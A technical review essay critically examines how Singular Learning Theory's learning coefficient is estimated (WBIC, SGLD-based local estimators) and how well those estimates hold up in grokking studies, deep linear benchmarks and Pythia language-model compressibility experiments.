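*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) proposes that the number of training steps between memorization and generalization depends exponentially on the change in free energy, computed as $nL_n + \lambda\log n$ with an estimated local coefficient. The proposal is an analogy to Arrhenius's law in chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier that the molecules must cross.

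He trained 500 networks on the same task, with $p = 53$ and 40% of the pairs, and 168 of them grokked. A plot of the logarithm of the delay against the change in free energy had a negative slope, which he calls consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit explained little of the variation. It is also unclear whether the slope should be negative, because the formula as printed implies a positive slope when the effective inverse temperature is positive.

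Even a good fit would provide little evidence about the formula. Arrhenius's law concerns the height of the barrier between two states, which the difference between their free energies does not determine. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work. The training loss is also close to zero before and after grokking, so the change in free energy is approximately $\log n$, or 7.0, times the change in the estimated coefficient. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the time to grok varies with the change in this coefficient.

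He repeated the experiment with 60 runs of the superposition model. The slope was positive, but it became negative when he used a different method to detect the transitions. He judges the result inconclusive.

Lakkapragada's remaining experiments compare estimated learning coefficients with theoretical ones. He fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 samples, so the largest models had twice as many parameters as samples. Polynomial regression is a regular model, so the theoretical value is half the number of parameters. The estimates were well below that, and they were lower when the inputs came from a narrower interval. The likely reason is that high powers of the input have almost no effect on the predictions. For inputs between $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$, the mean square of $x^{10}$ is about $5\times10^{-8}$, so with unit noise it takes about 20 million samples to determine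 that term's coefficient. As in the regular model with 10,000 uneven curvatures, the learning coefficient at 500 samples is therefore far below its limit. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs creates singularities, because two different polynomials could agree on the interval, but a polynomial is determined by its values on any interval.

The theory did better for linear networks that multiply a 100 × $r$ matrix by an $r$ × 100 matrix. If the target also has rank $r$, the coefficient should be $100r - \frac12r^2$. Ignoring any constant term, the curve fitted to the estimates was $87.3r - 0.43r^2$, which is 11% below the theoretical value at $r = 100$. These networks again had 500 samples and up to 20,000 parameters. But each sample has 100 outputs, which gives 50,000 observed values, and 500 inputs are enough to determine all 100 input directions.

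In a footnote, Lakkapragada also compares a wide ReLU network that memorizes a sine-wave task with a linear regression on sines and cosines that generalizes. The memorizing network had the smaller estimated coefficient, which shows that a low coefficient alone is not a sign of generalization. The result does not contradict the explanation of grokking as a move between regions of one network, because these are two different models.

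### From 18 parameters to millions

The formula clearly succeeded only in predicting the switch from pentagons to hexagons, in a network with 18 parameters and more than 30 samples per parameter. None of these experiments sampled the full posterior of a network with more parameters than samples. In the grokking studies, where $d$ was largest, the researchers sampled only near trained parameters and did not compare the size of the estimates with theory.

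There is reason to expect the crossover formula to do worse in large networks, because the constants tend to grow with the number of parameters, as in the bound for the million-parameter ReLU network. In the superposition model, the constants differ by at most a few units, while $\Delta\lambda\log n$ is 9.6 at the crossover, so an incomplete constant moved the crossover by only a factor of two.

Suppose one solution of a large network has a loss 0.01 lower than another's and a coefficient 100 higher. If their constants are equal, the posterior switches to the more accurate solution at about 117,000 samples. If the more accurate solution's constant is higher by 1,000, the switch comes at about 223,000. If it is lower by 1,000, there is no switch, because the more accurate solution has the lower free energy at every $n$. In a network with a million parameters, a difference of 1,000 averages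 0.001 per parameter. Predicting the order of the two solutions would require knowing the constants to that precision, and they cannot be derived from the coefficients alone.

The division into regions carries over to large networks because it is exact at any size. The small experiments also support the qualitative claim that which solution is favored changes as data accumulate. A quantitative prediction for a large network would require the free energy of each region at the actual sample size, which could be estimated, for instance, by sampling each region over a range of temperatures and integrating the average loss. This replaces the asymptotic formula with a direct measurement, but it works only if the sampler explores each region properly, which Murfet and colleagues already doubted with two small layers.

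## What do estimates of the learning coefficient in large networks measure?

Nobody can reliably sample the whole posterior of a large network, so researchers estimate learning coefficients at that scale by sampling near one trained parameter and recording how much the loss rises. The method comes from Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which approximates a free energy with an average loss.

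### From a free energy to an average loss

Write $\mathbb E^\beta$ for the average over the tempered posterior, whose density is proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\varphi(w)$. Let $Z_n(\beta)$ be its normalizing constant. The derivative of $-\log Z_n(\beta)$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\mathbb E^\beta[nL_n(w)]$, and $Z_n(0) = 1$, so

$$F_n = \int_0^1\mathbb E^\beta[nL_n(w)]\,d\beta .$$

This identity holds for every $n$ and $d$. The average loss falls as $\beta$ rises, so exactly one inverse temperature $\beta^*$ between 0 and 1 makes $\mathbb E^{\beta^*}[nL_n(w)]$ equal to $F_n$. Sampling at $\beta^*$ would give the free energy in a single run.

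Where the volume law holds, $\mathbb E^\beta[nL_n]$ is about $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda/\beta$. Setting this equal to $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$ gives $\beta^* \approx 1/\log n$. Watanabe proved that this is the leading behaviour of $\beta^*$ for every model that meets his conditions, and WBIC is the average of $nL_n$ at $\beta = 1/\log n$.

Outside the asymptotic regime, $\beta^*$ can be quite different from $1/\log n$. In the regular model with 10,000 parameters and curvatures $1/i^2$, the complexity term $A(n)$ grows like $\frac\pi2\sqrt n$ over a wide range of $n$, and $\lambda(n)$ like $\frac\pi4\sqrt n$, so $\beta^*$ is about ¼ throughout that range. At 60,000 samples, $1/\log n$ is 0.09, and WBIC without sampling noise would give a complexity term of 632 instead of the correct 378. This is still far closer than $\lambda\log n$, which is about 55,000.

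### Sampling around one parameter

To estimate the coefficient at a trained parameter $w^*$, *The Local Learning Coefficient* applies the free energy formula to a small ball around $w^*$. Subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ from the local free energy and dividing by $\log n$ gives the local learning coefficient (LLC) approximately. The paper then replaces the hard edge of the ball with a Gaussian restraint of strength $\gamma$, which turns the tempered posterior into

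$$p(w) \propto \exp\Bigl\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\Bigr\},$$

and replaces the local free energy with a local WBIC. Since dividing by $\log n$ is the same as multiplying by $\beta$, the estimator is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb E[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr), \qquad \beta = \frac1{\log n} .$$

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards $w^*$.

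1. Start at $w = w^*$.
2. Draw a minibatch and compute the gradient of its average loss.
3. Move $w$ by $\frac\epsilon2$ times the sum of $-n\beta$ times that gradient and the restoring force $\gamma(w^*-w)$, then add Gaussian noise of variance $\epsilon$ to each parameter.
4. Record the minibatch loss, which the gradient computation supplies anyway.
5. After many steps, discard the early ones, average the remaining losses, subtract $L_n(w^*)$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

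Each step takes about as much compute as a training step, but the method is not guaranteed to sample exactly, because minibatch gradients add extra noise and the step size is finite.

The estimate also depends on the reference loss. The definition takes $w^*$ to be a minimum of the population loss, but in practice $w^*$ is the end point of training on the same data used for the estimate. *The Local Learning Coefficient* treats this double use of the data as a minor concern. In a regular model it even improves the estimate. With the true optimum $w_0$ as reference, the estimate averages $\frac d2(1 - 1/\log n)$, which is 9% too low at 60,000 samples, and using the minimizer of the training loss instead removes this bias. A network with many spare units is different because its training loss at $w^*$ can be far below its training loss at $w_0$.

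It also hasn't been proved that the restrained posterior gives the LLC. *The Local Learning Coefficient* conjectures that it does under suitable conditions on $\gamma$. Some condition is necessary because a Gaussian is positive everywhere, so if $\gamma$ stays fixed while $n$ goes to infinity, the best and most degenerate parameters eventually dominate the integral, however far they are from $w^*$. In practice, a short run that never leaves the neighbourhood of $w^*$ hides this problem.

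### What a finite $n\beta$ measures

Ignoring sampling noise, $\hat\lambda$ is $n\beta$ times the average of $K$ under weights $e^{-n\beta K}$ and a Gaussian prior around $w^*$. This is the effective coefficient $\lambda(n)$ for a local prior, with $n\beta$ in place of $n$. At 60,000 samples and $\beta = 1/\log n$, $n\beta$ is 5,453. A perfect sampler would therefore give the effective coefficient at about 5,500 samples, which may be far from both $\lambda$ and $\lambda(60{,}000)$.

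In the model with curvatures $1/i^2$ and its original prior, the reported estimate would be 57, while the effective coefficient is 189 at 60,000 samples and its limit is 5,000. For the tanh network that learns zero, the reported estimate would be at most about 2, while the true coefficient is 5.65.

The restraint adds a cutoff of its own. If the loss is quadratic near $w^*$, a direction of curvature $h$ contributes

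$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. Directions with $h$ well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$ count for nearly ½, and those well below it count for almost nothing. The settings $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ therefore decide how fine a detail of the loss the estimate can register.

A very large $n\beta$ does not recover $\lambda$ either, because the sampler uses only the training loss. When a network interpolates noisy labels, the learning coefficient of that loss is half the number of labels.

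### How large is the error when the theory applies?

Even in the asymptotic regime, WBIC converges slowly. Its expansion is

$$\mathrm{WBIC} = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n + U_n\sqrt{\tfrac12\lambda\log n} + O_p(1),$$

where $U_n$ is a random number with mean zero. Dividing by $\log n$ leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ in $\lambda$.

Watanabe's two-temperature estimator does not need $L_n(w_0)$. It computes WBIC at $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both multiples of $1/\log n$, and divides the difference by $1/\beta_1 - 1/\beta_2$. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) gives a short proof that its error is also of order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.30 at 60,000 samples and 0.19 at $10^{12}$. Halving it requires raising the sample size to the fourth power, from 60,000 to about $10^{19}$.

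Takio and Suzuki propose to subtract the Bayes training loss $T_n$ instead:

$$\hat\lambda_T = \frac{\mathrm{WBIC} - nT_n}{\log n} .$$

This estimator needs one sampling run at $\beta = 1/\log n$ and another at $\beta = 1$, but it doesn't require choosing a second temperature. The proven rate is the same, $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so the gain is in the constants. One reason for the gain, in a regular model that can represent $q$, is that two errors cancel in the subtraction. WBIC is on average $d/2$ less than $nL_n(w_0) + \frac d2\log n$, and $nT_n$ is on average $d/2$ less than $nL_n(w_0)$.

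They compared the estimators by fitting a mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 samples from a single Poisson distribution, a case where $\lambda = 0.75$. The table includes the estimator from *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, which is $\beta^2$ times the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood.

| estimator | mean | standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| two temperatures, $1/\log n$ and $1.5/\log n$ | 0.777 | 0.23 |
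| two temperatures, $1/\log n$ and $5/\log n$ | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| posterior variance | 0.754 | 0.13 |
| training loss subtracted | 0.758 | 0.066 |

The new estimator is also less sensitive to a bad sampling run. In one run on a mixture of four Gaussians with $\lambda = 1.25$, outliers pushed the variance-based estimate to 4.07 and the new estimate to 1.59, because outliers affect a variance quadratically but affect an average, which the new estimator uses, only linearly. All these models have only a handful of parameters, and full sampling at $\beta = 1$ is not feasible for large networks.

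### Checks against known coefficients

Deep linear networks are the largest networks whose $\lambda$ is known, so they are the main benchmark. Furman and Lau generated 545 of them at random, in six size classes from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters. Networks in the largest class had up to 40 layers and widths between 500 and 3,000. They drew the true weight matrices at random, lowered the rank of about half of them, and used 100,000 samples for the two smallest classes and a million for the rest. Each run took between 10,000 and 50,000 steps, and they kept only the last tenth.

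The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, even when the procedure started from parameters found by gradient descent instead of the true ones. This agreement is the best evidence that the procedure can measure a learning coefficient in a network with millions of parameters.

The benchmark is easier than a real application, though. In the largest class $d$ is about 100 times $n$, but 3,000 independent samples are enough to determine a linear map on 3,000 inputs. With a million samples, the training loss and the population loss therefore have the same minimizers. The labels also contain no noise, so the random term that slows WBIC down is largely absent.

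The theoretical value is also the global coefficient, whereas the sampler explores one neighbourhood. Furman and Lau expect the global and local coefficients to be close but say they are not certain. The two coefficients can differ noticeably. In the two-layer linear network of width 10 that learns the zero map, the global coefficient $\lambda$ is 37.5, but near a parameter where one matrix is zero and the other invertible, the loss is quadratic in 100 entries and the local coefficient is 50. A gap of this size is hard to see on a logarithmic plot that covers five orders of magnitude.

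To check the sampler, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which uses the gradient over the full data set and rejects steps that would distort the distribution. They used a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs. Their estimates agreed at every sample size from 100 to 100,000, so minibatches have little effect on the estimate in that network. The network's true coefficient is unknown, however, so the comparison cannot show that either estimate equals $\lambda$.

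Their practical advice is mostly about step size and run length. If the step is too small or the run too short, the sampler has not spread out and the estimate is too low. If the step is too large, the estimate is too high or the run diverges. They recommend waiting until the loss is flat and warn that a long, slow rise can mean a serious underestimate.

The benchmark's longest runs on its largest networks took 50,000 steps of size $2\times10^{-8}$, which cover 0.001 units of simulated time. A direction with posterior variance $v$ takes about $2v$ units to settle, so by a rough calculation only directions with curvature above 0.03 settle in that time. The benchmark worked because the directions that matter there are steep enough. In a network with many shallow directions, runs this short would underestimate the learning coefficient.

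### Image models and language models

No one knows $\lambda$ for a trained image or language model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* therefore compares estimates with one another, and states that the values for its image network, the convolutional network ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, cannot be calibrated. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero in most runs. A measure of complexity would be expected to show this pattern, but so could any quantity that responds to how sharply the loss rises around the solution.

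In the largest published test with language models, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared the estimated LLC with how far a model's weights can be compressed. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They rounded each weight to one of about $n_q$ evenly spaced values and found the smallest $n_q$ that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. For a large range of checkpoints in each model, this critical $n_q$ was close to linear in the estimated LLC, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98 after they excluded the checkpoints that did not fit the linear range.

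Their sampler settings are far from those of the linear benchmark.

| network | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | steps per chain | cutoff $\gamma/(n\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deep linear, about 1,000 parameters | 8,686 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| deep linear, about 100 million | 72,382 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.00001 |
| Pythia-14M | 30 | 300 | 200 | 10 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 300 | 100 | 10 |

The cutoffs are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark and the Pythia runs use different kinds of loss, and the Pythia runs also adapt the step size to each parameter. But the cutoffs differ by nearly a factor of a million, so accuracy in the benchmark is only weak evidence that the Pythia estimates are accurate. WBIC would use an $n\beta$ of 30 for about 150 samples.

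Urdshals and colleagues report that their estimates change with $\beta$, although in theory the factor $n\beta$ should cancel the effect. They call $1/\log n$ the only principled setting but say it is too small for stable estimation in their case. The claim that it is too small makes sense only if $n$ counts a small batch, since for the full training set $1/\log n$ would be far larger than the $\beta$ they used. Because the estimates depend on $\beta$, they compare only checkpoints of one model at identical settings, and they hypothesize that the temperature effect does not distort such comparisons. Their estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they describe these values as unrealistic.

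The size of the estimates is a further problem. By definition, $\hat\lambda/(n\beta)$ is the average rise in loss while the sampler runs, so an estimate of 100 at $n\beta = 30$ means a rise of 3.3. If $L_n$ is the average loss per token, the sampled networks assign the correct token a probability about 28 times lower, on a geometric average, than the trained model does. The estimate then describes how the loss behaves among networks that perform much worse than the trained model, far from the small $\varepsilon$ at which the volume law defines $\lambda$.

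A checkpoint in the middle of training is not a minimum of the loss either, and the LLC is defined only at a minimum. In a smaller experiment on deep linear networks, Furman and Lau replaced the labels with the current network's own outputs, which makes the current parameter an exact minimum. Their estimates rose in steps as training increased the rank of the learned map.

### What the link to description length requires

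Urdshals and colleagues support the comparison with a theorem about codes. A sender and a receiver share a model. The sender first transmits one distribution from a finite grid within the model, then the $n$ data points encoded with it. Distributions that occupy more parameter volume get shorter names. The theorem states that some such code exceeds the length of the ideal code, which uses the true distribution, by

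$$\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

The result requires independent samples, a finite set of outcomes, probabilities bounded away from zero and a model that contains the true distribution. The grid spacing must also allow a loss of about $a/n$ for some constant $a$. A coarser grid lengthens the description of the data by more than it shortens the name of the grid point, while a finer one uses a longer name to describe differences that $n$ samples cannot reveal. The volume law applies as $a/n$ goes to zero.

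The experiment holds the tolerance at 0.5. In the theorem's terms that corresponds to $n = 2a$, or a few samples if $a$ is near 1. For practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues offer a less formal argument. They require the volume of one rounding cell to be no larger than the volume of parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, which gives about

$$\frac\lambda d\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$$

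bits per parameter. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the logarithm is 1, so the formula predicts $\lambda/d$ bits.

This argument cannot explain the size of the measured effect. If the critical $n_q$ of Pythia-14M rises from 32 to 34 during training, the smallest change the rounding scheme allows, the difference is 0.09 bits per parameter. The formula would then need $\lambda$ to rise by 1.2 million, but the estimates of $\lambda$ are in the hundreds. The argument also omits the constant $c$ of the volume law, which may well matter more than the exponent at a tolerance of 0.5.

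The correlation has a simpler possible explanation. Rounding and sampling both perturb the weights by a finite amount and measure the resulting rise in loss. For a quadratic loss with all curvatures well below the cutoff, the estimate is $n\beta/(2\gamma)$ times the sum of the curvatures, and the rise in loss from rounding is proportional to the same sum. The two would then be correlated even without a volume law. Both quantities also increase with training time in most of the models, which by itself produces some correlation.

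One result does not fit this explanation neatly. Urdshals and colleagues measured how much Gaussian noise in the weights raises the loss by 0.5. This noise level should track the estimate especially well when the noise is the same size for every weight, but they found a more complicated relation in that case and suspect that growing weights are the reason. When the noise was proportional to each weight, the level mostly fell as the estimate rose, as they expected.

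### Learning coefficients or thermodynamic quantities?

Furman and Lau conclude from the linear benchmark that the procedure estimates the learning coefficient, at least for deep linear networks. They add that its accuracy for nonlinear networks cannot be checked until mathematicians derive exact values for more of them. Vaintrob accepts that the same measurements are slopes of a free energy, but denies that they reveal a singularity in realistic networks.

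The thermodynamic reading has an exact identity behind it. Applied to the restrained posterior, with the Gaussian normalized as a prior, the integral for $F_n$ gives

$$F_n(w^*,\gamma) - nL_n(w^*) = \int_0^1\hat\lambda(\beta)\,\frac{d\beta}\beta ,$$

where $\hat\lambda(\beta)$ is the ideal estimate at inverse temperature $\beta$. The estimates at all temperatures together therefore determine the local free energy at any $n$ and $d$, whether or not the loss has a singularity. One estimate is enough only if the curve is flat over most of the range, and then the integral reduces to about $\lambda\log n$.

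*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses the estimates in a way that fits this reading better than the other. It treats the LLC estimate as one of several posterior averages that describe a network's internal structure, and computes how these averages respond to small changes in the training data. In one experiment, transformers learn to classify strings of brackets, and two rules fit the training data perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only that there are equally many of each kind. Wang and Murfet reweighted the data to raise the estimated coefficient of one solution, and the share of retrained networks that learned each rule shifted.

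That method needs a derivative with respect to the data distribution. An average at finite $n\beta$ has one, but $\lambda$ is always rational, so it can only stay constant or jump as the distribution changes. Wang and Murfet describe what they adjust as the LLC, but the quantity that responds to a small reweighting is the effective coefficient at their chosen $n\beta$. They justify the experiment with the formula's prediction that, when two solutions have equal loss, the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower coefficient. By the integral above, an estimate at one temperature shows which solution gets more weight only if their effective coefficients are in the same order at the other temperatures that matter.

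As with approximate singularities, a scan over $n\beta$ would distinguish between the readings, because a long plateau at the height of a simplified model's coefficient would justify calling the estimate a learning coefficient. A plateau alone would not prove a singularity, since the regular model with ten steep directions and 9,990 shallow ones also has one. Comparing the plateau's height with the sum of $\frac12 n\beta h/(n\beta h+\gamma)$ over the measured curvatures $h$ would show whether a quadratic loss accounts for the plateau.

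A test at a single temperature takes less compute. The variance estimator, $\beta^2$ times the posterior variance of $nL_n$, equals the learning capacity of LaMont and Wiggins with $n\beta$ in place of $n$, so it falls below $\hat\lambda$ wherever $\hat\lambda$ increases with $\beta$. The test requires losses over the full data set, because scatter between minibatches would inflate the variance.

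Scans over $n\beta$ have been published for small networks, and in Vaintrob's scan of the tanh network that learns zero, the estimate rose steadily. Furman and Lau's comparison of two samplers also amounts to a scan, since setting $\beta = 1/\log n$ gives $n\beta = 22$ at 100 samples and 8,686 at 100,000, but they do not discuss whether the estimates level off. The Pythia study keeps $n\beta$ at 30 throughout.

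Scanning $n\beta$ for a language model would take a lot of compute. Each increase in $n\beta$ requires a smaller step, and $\gamma$ must be small enough that the restraint does not control the estimate. The chains then take longest to settle along the shallow directions, which determine whether the curve keeps rising. One estimate for Pythia-6.9B, with 100 steps per chain, took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU.
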